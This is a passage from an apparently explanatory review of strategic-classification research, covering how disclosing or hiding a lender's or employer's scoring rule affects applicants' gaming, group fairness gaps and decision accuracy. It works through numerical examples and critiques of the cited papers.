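For naive people, the utility gap is zero at σ = 0.674, but both groups are worse off. The lower-cost group's net gain has fallen from 0.375 to 0.034. The higher-cost group, which the policy was supposed to help, has seen its net gain fall by four fifths, from 0.167 to 0.034. A chart of the gap alone would hide these losses and make σ = 0.674 look like the ideal disclosure.

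The identity shows that this is unavoidable in the model. Errors can only reduce a group's net gain, so when both groups know equally little, vagueness closes the gap only by making both worse off. Avasarala and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fairness and utility, in which a decision-maker who wants fairness has to withhold some information.

Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap narrows because some people become worse off and nobody becomes better off. The standard objection, associated with Derek Parfit, is that such a change can't be an improvement. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a city that equalizes access to public housing by abolishing it.

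Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that many methods for making algorithms fairer similarly reduce gaps by making the better-off group worse off. In their main example, a screening system misses more cancers among black patients than among white patients. After improving it for black patients as far as they can, its developers remove the remaining difference by making it miss more cancers among white patients, which helps no black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to targets that specify only the difference between groups, not the level at which the groups should be equal. A target of zero for the utility gap has the same flaw, since it is met equally well whether both groups gain 0.034 or both gain 0.3.

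There is evidence that this happens in practice. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer of the true cases in every group. In tests in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a method that adjusts decision thresholds met its fairness target but lost 13.3 percentage points of accuracy, both overall and for the worst-served group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta adopted under a legal settlement to even out who sees ads for opportunities. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also made the ads more expensive for advertisers, so people saw fewer of them.

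Few theories of justice would support keeping the rule vague to close the gap. If the aim is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, the bank should publish its weights, because the smaller of the two groups' net gains is largest at σ = 0. Publishing the weights is also best if the aim is to give priority to people who have less, or to get everyone above some minimum.

Someone who values both equality and welfare could still prefer some vagueness, but only if they cared a great deal about equality. For naive people, each one-point reduction in the gap lowers the combined net gain of a pair of applicants, one from each group, by about 2.3 points.

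Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for each group instead of requiring equality. In the loan example, full publication meets any minimum that some level of vagueness can meet. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping equality as a goal but adding a baseline below which no group may fall. If the baseline is what each group gains under full publication, the bank can't add any noise.

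*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) shows that the wording of such a rule matters. A rule that requires the same share of each group to be above the minimum can be met by pushing people in both groups below it.

The gap is still a useful measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that differences between groups are a helpful warning sign. A utility gap of 0.208 shows the bank that its rule rewards something one group can do more easily. The bank could respond by changing the rule or by making it easier for the other group to do the same.

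### Reasons to accept some levelling down

People who value equality in itself can accept levelling down without further argument, but Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few philosophers hold such a strict view. The more persuasive arguments are based on the effects of equality.

Levelling down can remove an unfair advantage. Mittelstadt and colleagues point to American colleges that spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Most colleges couldn't afford to spend that much on everyone, so equality requires some cuts. The lower-cost group's advantage in the loan example is arguably just as undeserved, since it comes from having savings and easy access to credit cards. But a college that cuts one team's budget can spend the money on another, whereas nobody else receives what lower-cost applicants lose when a vague disclosure leads them to waste effort.

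Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. This was a temporary step towards extending a right, and many gay and lesbian residents supported it. A bank that keeps its weights vague indefinitely is not taking such a step.

The case for keeping the rule vague is stronger when people compete for a fixed number of places. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that limited resources make unavoidable from losses that come only from the way a method enforces equality. The bank can tell every applicant the weights, but if it has money for only half of them, one applicant's extra points can lead to another being denied a loan.

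Suppose the two groups are the same size and everyone starts with the same features. Under full publication, every lower-cost applicant scores higher than every higher-cost applicant, so the lower-cost group gets every loan. If people are naive and σ is 0.674, some lower-cost applicants work on the wrong things and some higher-cost applicants get lucky, so the higher-cost group gets about 27% of the loans. This is no longer levelling down, because some higher-cost applicants are better off than under full publication. The calculation assumes that people respond to the weights as they did before, although in a real competition they would also have to consider what others do.

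*Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) models such a competition. A school with a fixed number of places ranks its applicants, and members of one group score lower for the same skill and effort because they have fewer resources. The school can admit the top 20% for certain, or it can hold a lottery with even odds among the top 40%. Liu and colleagues prove that a wider lottery narrows the difference in welfare between equally skilled applicants from the two groups, provided that both are in the lottery. In many cases it also raises the disadvantaged group's chances of admission, which are highest when the lottery includes all applicants. However, a wider lottery leaves the school with lower-scoring students.

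The lottery and the vague disclosure both add randomness, but the lottery reduces what applicants can gain by trying harder, so they put in less effort. Naive applicants who receive a vague disclosure put in more effort and direct it badly. A lottery is therefore a less wasteful way to use chance to help a disadvantaged group.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, instead put the noise in the decision-maker's information about applicants. In their example, two groups are equally qualified but have different costs of gaming, and the decision-maker uses one cut-off for both. The smaller group suffers more wrong decisions whether its costs are higher or lower. With the right amount of noise, decisions become equally accurate for both groups, and in some cases more accurate overall. This is only one example with a single feature, but it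 shows that noise can narrow a gap without making decisions less accurate on average for either group.

### What the model leaves out

Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that linear rules and normally distributed noise are simplifications. The assumption of a linear rule matters more. When every point is worth the same, overestimating a weight is exactly as bad for the applicant as underestimating it. This is no longer true when the bank just accepts or rejects, because an applicant who does slightly too much still gets the loan, while one who does slightly too little has spent her money for nothing.

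The noise is also the same size for every weight, but a bank could describe some weights precisely and others vaguely. In the loan example, blurring only the weight of unused credit would do less damage, because the groups' costs differ most there. For naive people, the utility gap would then close at σ ≈ 0.79, with a net gain of 0.0625 for each group. This is nearly twice the 0.034 they get when both weights are blurred, but far below what either group gains under full publication. Either way, the bank would have to know both groups' costs to find the right σ.

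The model's most important omission is the bank's interest in accurate scores. In the model, every point an applicant gains counts as a benefit, even if she gained it by opening cards she never uses. If vaguer disclosure reduced that kind of gaming, better lending decisions might justify the applicants' losses. But it doesn't reduce gaming by naive people, at least on average, because they change their features by the same average amount at every σ. Bayesian people who expect low weights do change less as the disclosure gets vaguer, but they make less effort to pay their bills on time as well as opening fewer unused cards. Hikri and Rosenfeld choose what to disclose purely to maximise accuracy. Avasarala and colleagues leave the combination of accuracy and fairness to future work, and expect it to strengthen the case for partial disclosure where people game the rule.

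## What if one group already knows more about the rule than another?

So far, both groups have started with the same beliefs about the bank's weights. If one group starts out better informed, publishing the weights lets the other catch up, and in the models below the informed group is no worse off. When the groups differ only in their costs, by contrast, a decision-maker can narrow the utility gap by staying vague, but this makes both groups worse off.

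### Learning a hidden rule from friends

People often learn how a lender scores applicants from friends and relatives who have already applied. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022) model this in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*. In their model, the lender publishes nothing about its rule. The first applicants in each group apply without changing their features and receive scores. Later applicants see the features and scores of earlier applicants in their own group and look for the weights that best fit those scores.

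What they can learn depends on how their friends differ. Suppose the bank's weights are again 1 for repayment and 0.5 for unused credit, and nobody in a group has a credit card, so everyone's unused credit is 0. Friends with repayment figures of 1 and 2 score 1 and 2. The weight on repayment must therefore be 1, but any weight on unused credit fits equally well. Bechavod and colleagues assume that people choose the smallest weights that fit, because people are cautious about putting effort into a change that may not help. This group therefore acts as if unused credit counted for nothing.

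In general, the features of each group g vary only in certain directions, which together form a subspace. A matrix Πg projects any list of weights onto that subspace. If the bank uses the weights θ, the group's estimate is Πgθ, and its members change their features by

Δx = Ag⁻¹Πgθ.

For the group without cards, Πg keeps the first weight and replaces the second with zero.

A projection can also blend weights. Suppose everyone in another group has unused credit equal to their repayment figure. A friend with 1 on both features scores 1.5, so the group can work out only that the two weights add to 1.5. The smallest weights with that sum are 0.75 and 0.75. Members of this group therefore put too much effort into unused credit and too little into repayment, even though their estimate predicts every friend's score perfectly.

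One example from outside the group would correct either mistake. If the bank showed an applicant with 1 on both features and a score of 1.5 to the group without cards, its members could work out the missing weight exactly, because the model's scores are linear and contain no error.

People may also copy successful applicants without working out any rule. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, model applicants who change their features until they closely resemble someone they know the bank accepted. Two applicants with the same record and the same costs may act differently because they know different people. Someone who knows no accepted applicant has nobody to copy, and a few profiles of accepted applicants would help that person more than a table of weights.

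### A rule that suits what people know

Bechavod and colleagues ask what a well-meaning decision-maker would do about this. They measure improvement as the change in people's true quality, not in their scores. In their model, the decision-maker knows θ∗, the weights that predict true quality, and scores people using weights θ. Every change in a feature changes true quality in proportion to that feature's weight in θ∗, so the model contains no gaming.

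The decision-maker chooses θ to make the two groups' average improvements add up to as much as possible. Larger weights always produce larger changes, so the model caps the sum of the squared weights at 1. The best rule is then proportional to

(Π₁A₁⁻¹ + Π₂A₂⁻¹)θ∗.

The rule that produces the most total improvement gives more weight to features that people can change easily and features that both groups know about. In one of the paper's examples, three features have true weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and all are equally hard for everyone to change. The first group knows about features 1 and 3, and the second about features 2 and 3. Using the true weights as the rule produces a total improvement of about 1.11. Giving all three features the same weight produces about 1.15 because both groups respond to the third feature, even though it matters only half as much as each of the others. The decision-maker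 accepts a less accurate rule to get more improvement.

### When the best overall rule makes a group worse

A rule that maximises total quality can still reduce one group's quality. In the paper's example, only the second of two features affects quality. For the first group, lowering feature 1 makes it easier to raise feature 2, so the best overall rule penalises feature 1. The second group can see only that penalty. Its members lower feature 1, and because their two features tend to move together, feature 2 falls as well. If the true weight of feature 2 is 1, the first group's quality rises by 2.11 and the second group's falls by 0.16.

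This example combines different knowledge with different kinds of costs. Bechavod and colleagues conclude that different knowledge is not enough by itself to make a group worse, and state that no group gets worse if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. That claim holds when each group knows the weights of some list of features, but not when a group's knowledge blends features.

For example, suppose that each open account adds 1 to an applicant's quality, each unit of debt subtracts 5, and every change takes the same effort for everyone. Nobody in the first group has any debt, so its members can learn only the weight on accounts. In the second group, debt always equals the number of accounts, so its members can learn only the sum of the two weights. The best overall rule gives accounts a weight of −0.45 and debt a weight of −0.89. The second group responds by cutting both,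 and its quality rises by 2.68. The first group learns only that accounts lower its score, so it closes some, and its quality falls by 0.45. With the true weights, scaled down to the same size, the second group would have gained 1.57 and the first 0.20. The paper's proof wrongly assumes that the product of two projection matrices is always positive semi-definite.

If everyone knows all the weights and the decision-maker uses the accurate rule θ∗, each group improves by θ∗ᵀAg⁻¹θ∗, which is always positive. Bechavod and colleagues suggest that this gives a bank a reason to publish its rule, because it can keep its most accurate rule and still get better applicants. The argument is weaker for a real bank, whose applicants may respond by opening cards they never use rather than by becoming more creditworthy.

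### How much the groups' knowledge overlaps

To measure how differently two groups see the same rule, Bechavod and colleagues use the distance between their two estimates of it:

r = ‖Π₁θ∗ − Π₂θ∗‖.

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the loan example, if one group knows both weights and the other knows only the weight on repayment, the estimates are (1, 0.5) and (1, 0), and r is 0.5. Bechavod and colleagues call r the information overlap proxy, although a larger value means less overlap.

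They prove that when both groups have the same costs, with every feature equally costly to change, the difference in improvement under the best overall rule is never more than r. The proof also yields the exact difference, which is

(‖Π₁θ∗‖² − ‖Π₂θ∗‖²) / ‖(Π₁ + Π₂)θ∗‖.

The gap depends on how much each group knows, while r also reflects differences in what they know. In the example with three features, the groups know different but equally useful things, so they improve by exactly the same amount even though r is 0.94.

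Bechavod and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. One has 24 features of credit card customers in Taiwan, and the other, Adult, has 14 features from US census records. They estimated θ∗ from each dataset, then split people into groups by characteristics that tend to shape social circles. They assumed that each group could learn the rule only along the five directions in which its members' features varied most, and that any given change was equally hard for everyone to make.

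| Data | Groups compared | Gap in improvement | Upper limit r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Aged 25 or under, over 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan | Graduate school or college, high school | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan | Married, not married | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult | Aged 35 or under, over 35 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Adult | Western countries, all others | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Adult | High school or more, less than high school | 0.20 | 0.77 |

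Every group improved, but by different amounts. The largest gap was between people from Western countries and everyone else. The smallest was between education groups in Taiwan, where r was ten times the actual gap. Someone who used r to decide which groups most needed help would have started with the wrong pair in the Taiwan data.

The features come from real people, but nobody observed what these people believed about any rule or how they formed their beliefs. The five-direction limit, the choice of social circles and the equal difficulty of changing every feature, including age, are all assumptions. The experiments show that groups whose records vary in different ways could end up with quite different improvements, but not that this happens in practice.

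In a further test, Bechavod and colleagues drew each entry of the cost matrices at random between −1 and 1, and one of the two age groups in the Taiwan data got worse. Matrices drawn this way will almost never meet the model's requirement that every change has a positive cost, and the paper describes no correction. The result is therefore weak support for the claim that a well-meant rule can harm a group.

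### Adding a disclosure

The decision-maker in this model can change its rule but not what people know. Avasarala and colleagues combine the model with the noisy disclosure, so that each group starts with its own partial knowledge and then receives the weights with random error of size σ. In their example, a bank's applicants include people with formal jobs, who know about steady income, tax returns and employer checks, and gig workers, who know about irregular earnings and alternative credit scores.

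Group g's prior has mean Πgθ∗ and spread γ in every weight, so its members' first guesses are right about the part of the rule they know and zero for the rest. They then give the disclosure weight β, as before.

Averaging over the noise gives

score gap = (1 − β) θ∗ᵀ(A₁⁻¹Π₁ − A₂⁻¹Π₂)θ∗ + β θ∗ᵀ(A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹)θ∗.

As with equal priors, the gap between groups is a weighted average of the gap with no disclosure and the gap under full publication. Whether greater precision narrows or widens it therefore depends only on which of those two gaps is larger.

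### When disclosure narrows the score gap

Disclosure raises a group's score by revealing weights it did not know. With the same costs as before, someone in the lower-cost group gains 0.5 points from knowing the weight on repayment and 0.25 from knowing the weight on unused credit. For the higher-cost group, the figures are 0.25 and 0.083. The table shows the score gap for four combinations of starting knowledge.

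| Lower-cost group knows | Higher-cost group knows | Score gap, no disclosure | Score gap, full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights | Repayment only | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Repayment only | Repayment only | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| Repayment only | Both weights | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| Unused credit only | Repayment only | 0 | 0.417 |

Publication narrows the gap only in the first row, where the higher-cost group learns something the lower-cost group already knows. In the second row, neither group knows the weight on unused credit before publication. The gap widens because the lower-cost group gains three times as many points from learning it.

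Avasarala and colleagues prove a general version of this. If more disclosure narrows the score gap regardless of the weights, the lower-cost group must already know everything the higher-cost group knows. If it widens the gap regardless of the weights, the higher-cost group must already know everything the lower-cost group knows.

When each group knows a list of weights, as in the table, the condition for narrowing the gap is stricter. The lower-cost group must know every weight, because it would gain more than the other group from learning any weight that neither knows. For a particular rule, it is enough that the higher-cost group would gain more points from learning its unknown weights than the lower-cost group would from learning its own.

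### Why the score gap rarely closes

When the bank publishes the full rule, the lower-cost group always gains more points. The score gap can therefore reach zero at some level of vagueness only if the higher-cost group is ahead when the bank discloses nothing. Avasarala and colleagues show that this can hold for every possible rule only if the higher-cost group knows the whole rule and the lower-cost group does not. They expect such cases to be rare, and conclude that a decision-maker can usually reduce the score gap but not eliminate it.

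When each group's knowledge is a list of the rule's weights, the condition is even harder to meet, because the lower-cost group's list would have to be empty. If both groups knew even one of the same weights, a rule that relied only on that weight would put the lower-cost group ahead.

The gap can close more easily for one particular rule. Suppose that in the loan example the higher-cost group knows both weights and the lower-cost group knows only the weight on unused credit. With no disclosure, the higher-cost group is ahead by 0.083 points. If γ is 1, the score gap is zero at σ = √5 ≈ 2.24, where both groups gain 0.333 points on average. Under full publication, the higher-cost group would still gain 0.333, but the lower-cost group would gain 0.75. Closing the gap this way would therefore be levelling down, and both groups would have a lower net gain than under full publication.

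### Two groups with the same costs

To see the effect of knowledge alone, suppose that every change costs the same for both groups, A = I, and that γ is 1. One group knows both weights and the other knows only the weight on repayment. The score gap is then

0.25(1 − β),

which falls from 0.25 with no disclosure to zero under full publication. The utility gap is 0.125(1 − β)², which also falls to zero, and faster. The table gives each group's average net gain.

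| σ | Net gain, informed group | Net gain, less informed group | Utility gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.460 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.344 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.465 | 0.385 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| No disclosure | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

Full publication closes the gap by raising the less informed group from 0.5 to 0.625, while the informed group stays where it was.

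A vague disclosure does much worse. At every σ in the middle of the table, both groups end up with less than if the bank had said nothing, even though both gaps are smaller. The less informed group benefits only if σ is below about 0.41. Above that, it loses more from the errors it picks up than it did from its original ignorance.

For equal costs in general, Avasarala and colleagues use the overlap measure to limit the size of the gap. The paper prints this limit as

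|score gap| ≤ (1 − β) ‖A‖⁻¹ ‖θ∗‖ r,

but the derivation gives ‖A⁻¹‖ where the paper has ‖A‖⁻¹. The norm of a matrix is its largest stretching effect, so ‖A‖⁻¹ depends on the feature that is most expensive to change and ‖A⁻¹‖ on the cheapest. The two agree when every feature costs the same, but otherwise the printed limit can be too low. Suppose repayment costs 4 and unused credit costs 1 for both groups, with the same knowledge as before. The score gap with no disclosure is 0.25, the printed limit is 0.14, and the corrected limit is 0.56. The limit for the utility gap contains the same slip.

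### When the informed group also has lower costs

This case uses the unequal costs of the baseline example, with γ still equal to 1. The lower-cost group knows both weights, and the higher-cost group knows only the weight on repayment. This is probably the more common pattern in practice, since money and useful contacts often go together.

| σ | Net gain, lower-cost group | Net gain, higher-cost group | Utility gap | Score gap |
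|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.433 |
| 0.92 | 0.189 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.093 | 0.162 | 0.483 |
| No disclosure | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The score gap narrows steadily as the disclosure gets more precise. The utility gap is 0.25 with no disclosure, falls to 0.103 at σ ≈ 0.92 and rises to 0.208 under full publication. At σ ≈ 0.92, both groups are worse off than with no disclosure and much worse off than under full publication.

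The dip occurs because the noise misleads the well-informed group. Its members already have the right weights, so they learn nothing from the disclosure, but they still move their estimates towards the noisy figures they receive. At σ = 0.92 they lose 0.186 as a result. The higher-cost group loses only 0.072 from the same noise, plus another 0.009 because of what its members still don't know about unused credit.

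With equal priors, the utility gap narrows and then widens again as the disclosure gets noisier, but only when γ is above a threshold. Here it does so for every γ, as Avasarala and colleagues' formula implies whenever the higher-cost group has more points to gain from disclosure. This happens because adding a little noise to an exact disclosure always narrows the gap, and the gap is wider with no disclosure than under full publication.

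This result assumes that both groups have the same γ, which is questionable. It means the informed group is as unsure about weights it already has right as the other group is about a weight it has never heard of. People who know a rule well would probably trust their own knowledge over a rough description. If the lower-cost group ignored the disclosure and kept its net gain of 0.375, the vague disclosure would harm only the group that needed the information, and the utility gap at σ = 0.92 would be 0.289, wider than with no disclosure.

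### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in cost

If one group knows less about the rule, there is more reason to disclose it precisely, because doing so raises that group. Disclosing less can narrow a gap caused by different costs, but only by lowering both groups.

When groups differ in both knowledge and costs, publishing the rule removes only the part of the gap that comes from knowledge. In the last example, the utility gap with no disclosure is 0.25, and publishing the weights removes 0.042 of it, or one sixth. The remaining 0.208 comes from the difference in costs.

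A bank that doesn't know why two groups' scores differ could therefore get some evidence by publishing its weights. If the gap shrinks, one group's ignorance of the rule was probably part of the cause. If it widens, the group that can raise its scores more easily has probably learned more that it could use, as in the second row of the earlier table. Neither result would be conclusive, since other things that affect scores may change at the same time.

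Publishing the rule can hurt the informed group when people compete for a fixed number of loans. Suppose that costs are equal, both groups are the same size, everyone starts with the same features, and there is only enough money to lend to half the applicants. If the rule is not published, informed applicants gain 1.25 points and the others gain 1, so the informed group gets all the loans. After publication everyone gains 1.25 points, and the informed group can expect half the loans. The other group gains the loans that the informed group loses, so this is not levelling down either.

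The case for publication also assumes that both groups understand what the bank publishes, and the complaints about SCHUFA's published score suggest that some people don't. In the example with equal costs, suppose the informed group reads the published weights correctly and the other group misreads them with a typical error of 0.5. The less informed group's net gain is then 0.46, compared with 0.5 if the bank had published nothing, and the utility gap grows from 0.125 to 0.165. If a group is likely to misread a table of weights, a few worked examples or free advice may help it more.

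## Does hiding the rule stop gaming and improve decisions?

Most firms keep their scoring rules secret and give gaming as the reason (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*). But people who don't know a rule still try to satisfy their best guess of it. A bank can work out how applicants will respond to its actual rule, but usually not how they will respond to their guesses about a hidden one. If the bank's rule already accounts for gaming, hiding it often leads to more wrong decisions.

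### How a small wrong guess causes many wrong decisions

The earlier bank has a cut-off of 0.75, and its applicants will raise their apparent chance of repaying by up to 0.25. Suppose for simplicity that their starting figures are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that everyone who starts at 0.5 or above will repay and nobody else will. If the bank publishes its cut-off, it lends to exactly the people who will repay, so it makes no mistakes.

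Now suppose the bank hides the cut-off, and applicants conclude from friends' experiences that it is 0.74. People who start between 0.49 and 0.74 raise their figure to 0.74. People between 0.74 and 0.75 do nothing, because they think they already pass. The bank turns all of them down, including every creditworthy applicant who starts between 0.5 and 0.75, so a guess that is wrong by 0.01 leads it to misjudge 25% of applicants.

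If people guess 0.76 instead, the harm is much smaller. Only those who start between 0.5 and 0.51 miss out, because the loan no longer seems worth the effort to them, and the bank misjudges 1%.

Hiding the cut-off deprives creditworthy people of the information they need to reach it.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues measure this loss. Write f for the bank's rule and f̂ for people's guess at it. Let err(f, g) be the share of people the bank misjudges when it applies f and they respond to g. Then

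price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Hiding the rule leaves the bank worse off by 0.25 when people guess 0.74 and by 0.01 when they guess 0.76. A negative figure would mean that the bank does better by hiding this particular rule.

The enlargement set, as Ghalme and colleagues call it, is everyone who would get a different decision depending on whether they respond to f or to f̂. They chose the name because this group can be much larger than the group on whom the two rules directly disagree. With a guess of 0.74, the rules disagree only about figures between 0.74 and 0.75, where 1% of applicants start. But everyone who games the guessed rule ends up in that band, so the enlargement set includes everyone who starts between 0.5 and 0.75.

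Hiding the rule changes these decisions in only one direction. Everyone in the enlargement set would get a loan under publication and doesn't get one when the rule is hidden. The reverse can't happen, because anyone who reaches an acceptable record by guessing could also have reached one by knowing the rule. It follows that

price of opacity = share of people who are qualified and in the set − share who are unqualified and in the set.

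The price must therefore be positive if the enlargement set contains more than 2 × err(f, f) of the population. The unqualified people in the set would all have got loans under the published rule, so they are among its mistakes and make up at most err(f, f) of the population. If the published rule misjudges 10% of people and the set contains 25%, at least 15% of the population are qualified people whom the bank now turns away. The price can also be positive when the set is smaller.

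### What happened with simulated borrowers

Ghalme and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with one feature, where the half of the population above the average is qualified. Each simulated person learned the rule from m past decisions. Hiding the rule increased the error rate by about 0.5 when m was very small. The increase levelled off at about 0.3 from m ≈ 100, although people's guesses were almost exactly right by then. In a related test with accurate guesses, the increase was about 0.35 in roughly half of the runs and zero in the others. This fits the example above, where a slightly low guess does great damage and a slightly high one does very little.

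Under the paper's formula, the price in this setting can't exceed 0.5, although the paper also states that it can come arbitrarily close to 1. At worst, hiding the rule turns away every qualified person, and they are half of the population here.

The second test used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American site where people lend to one another. The rule used six features, including available credit and the number of credit inquiries. A simple linear rule classified 84% of the unaltered records correctly. A rule that allows for gaming did about as well when simulated borrowers knew it. When they had to learn it from past cases, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower with a few cases and about 4 points lower with 4,096. With 1,024 cases, most borrowers changed their records in the right direction, but many stopped short of the cut-off.

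In the simulation, when borrowers had few past cases to learn from, the lender turned down roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers it would have accepted under a published rule. Some of them would have got loans if they had left their records alone. One woman's record was already good enough, but the lender had refused all but one of the people she could learn from, so she drew the wrong conclusion, altered her record and was refused.

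The data have two weaknesses. "Creditworthy" here means that Prosper had given the request a grade of B or better, so the test measures agreement with another score rather than repayment. The borrowers' responses are also simulated, and each borrower aims exactly at the rule she has guessed. Real people may leave a margin for error. If everyone who guessed 0.74 in the earlier example aimed for 0.76 to be safe, the bank would misjudge 1% of applicants instead of 25%.

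### Learning from last year's rule

Applicants can also learn from a decision-maker's past rules, such as the earlier cut-off scores that universities often publish. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker that judges one applicant per round, learns whether it was right, and can then change its rule.

A manipulation graph shows how applicants can change their records. Each point is a possible record, and an arrow runs from one record to another if a person with the first can turn it into the second. The in-degree of a record is the number of records that people can turn into it, and k_in is the largest in-degree in the graph. k_out is the largest number of records that any one person can reach.

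When the current rule is secret, applicants respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules. The most recent of these has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where the memory factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 0, applicants consider almost only the most recent of these rules, and if it is close to 1, they weight all past rules almost equally.

Suppose applicants to an engineering course have time either to retake the SAT, an American admission test, or to take advanced maths. The college has long admitted people with high SAT scores. It now finds that advanced maths prepares students for the course, so it starts admitting people who have taken advanced maths instead, without telling anyone. Good applicants go on retaking the SAT, and the college rejects them. After s rounds under the new rule, the old one still has a share of about γˢ in people's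 average of past rules. With γ = 0.9, this share is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven, so the college rejects seven good applicants before people switch to maths. If it had announced the change, it would have rejected none of them.

Secrecy can also make it harder for the college to learn from its mistakes. Suppose students from three preparatory courses can all switch to the same easy elective, and only one of the courses prepares them well. The college doesn't know which, and for now it admits none of these students. If it announces this, they have no reason to switch, so when the college later learns that it rejected a good student, her record shows which course she took. If it keeps the rule secret, students may switch in the hope of getting in. The college then sees only the elective and has to try the courses one by one.

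Shao and colleagues prove how many mistakes this can cause. Let d be the number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of applicants can force when nobody alters a record.

| What applicants know | Mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The current rule | Proportional to k_out × d |
| Past rules only | At most about (1 − γ)⁻¹ × k_in × k_out × d, ignoring a logarithmic factor |

Secrecy can therefore multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by k_in. Shao and colleagues construct cases of each, but leave open whether both factors can apply in full at once. The factor k_in also appears under a published rule if people with no chance of acceptance alter their records anyway.

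A college that keeps its rule secret can limit its mistakes by changing the rule less often. In one of the paper's methods, with γ = 0.9, the college keeps each rule until it has made 12 mistakes with it, which gives applicants time to catch up. Another method keeps total mistakes to a fixed multiple of the number of rules the college is considering, however long applicants' memories are.

These are worst-case results, in which applicants arrive in the most damaging order, so they don't show how bad secrecy usually is. The model also assumes that some rule would judge everyone correctly if people knew it, and that the decision-maker learns the truth about people it rejected, but a lender rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

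### When publishing makes applicants better

In Ghalme and colleagues' model, changing a record never makes a person better qualified, but in Wang and colleagues' model it can. A firm hires at a fixed wage and can't see which applicants are talented, so it looks at a causal feature and a proxy for talent. The causal feature, such as a degree, makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to get. Anyone could adopt the proxy, such as wearing glasses, with almost no effort.

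While the rule is secret, applicants know that degrees count but not that glasses do. If the firm publishes the rule, everyone wears glasses and the feature becomes useless, which is the loss firms fear. However, talented applicants can no longer rely on their glasses to stand out, and some who would not have bothered with a degree now get one.

Whether the firm gains depends on the cost of the degree. Suppose the wage is 1 and half of the applicants are talented. A talented worker produces 1.6 and any other worker 0, and a degree adds 0.4 to either. While the rule is secret, 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others wear glasses. The results below come from the formulas in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics* (Wang, 2024), a dissertation with a later version of the model. A wrong decision means rejecting a talented applicant or hiring an untalented one. Each arrow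 shows the change from the secret rule to the published one.

| Cost of a degree (talented, others) | Who gets a degree | Firm's profit per applicant | Wrong decisions | Applicants' average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15 | Everyone → everyone | 0.34 → 0.20 | 20% → 50% | 0.38 → 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.90 | Nobody → everyone | 0.14 → 0.20 | 20% → 50% | 0.50 → 0.30 |
| 0.50, 1.20 | Nobody → talented only | 0.14 → 0.50 | 20% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.25 |
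| 1.20, 1.50 | Nobody → nobody | 0.14 → 0 | 20% → 50% | 0.50 → 0 |

Publishing the rule improves accuracy only in the third row, where the degree is worth its cost to talented applicants but not to the others. In the second row, the firm hires everyone, so its decisions become less accurate, but its profit rises because everyone is more productive. This happens only if a degree adds more than 0.34. In the first and last rows, publishing makes the glasses uninformative without changing who gets a degree, so the firm is worse off.

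In both rows where the firm gains, applicants as a whole lose, because they pay for degrees they didn't need before. In other cases, both sides can gain. If a degree adds 0.6 and costs talented applicants 0.4 and the others 0.6, publishing the rule raises the firm's profit from 0.35 to 0.40 and applicants' average net gain from 0.375 to 0.5.

Wang and colleagues show that a firm can have the most to gain from publishing its rule when its hidden feature predicts talent very well, because that is when talented people have the least reason to get a degree. In the loan example, a bank that relies on unused credit may be giving reliable borrowers little reason to improve their repayment record.

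These results assume that people can't discover the hidden feature. If they could, the firm would lose the advantage of secrecy even without publishing the rule. The case for publishing is stronger if the hidden feature is hard to fake, because publishing the rule then destroys less information.

### Where hiding does help

Hiding the rule helps when most of the people rejected as a result are unqualified. Suppose the bank in the first example had ignored gaming and set its cut-off at 0.5. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone from 0.25 upwards gets a loan, and the bank misjudges 25% of applicants. If it hides the cut-off and people guess that it is 0.49, everyone who games the rule stops short of 0.5, and the bank makes no mistakes. Creditworthy people also don't have to raise their scores to 0.75.

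But this depends on people guessing too low. If they guess 0.505, everyone from 0.255 upwards gets a loan, and the bank misjudges 24.5%. Ghalme and colleagues show that a decision-maker can learn a good hidden rule if it knows exactly how people's guesses depend on the rule, though they consider such knowledge unrealistic. They also give an artificial example, with two overlapping groups of records, where the price of opacity stays well below zero no matter how many past cases people see.

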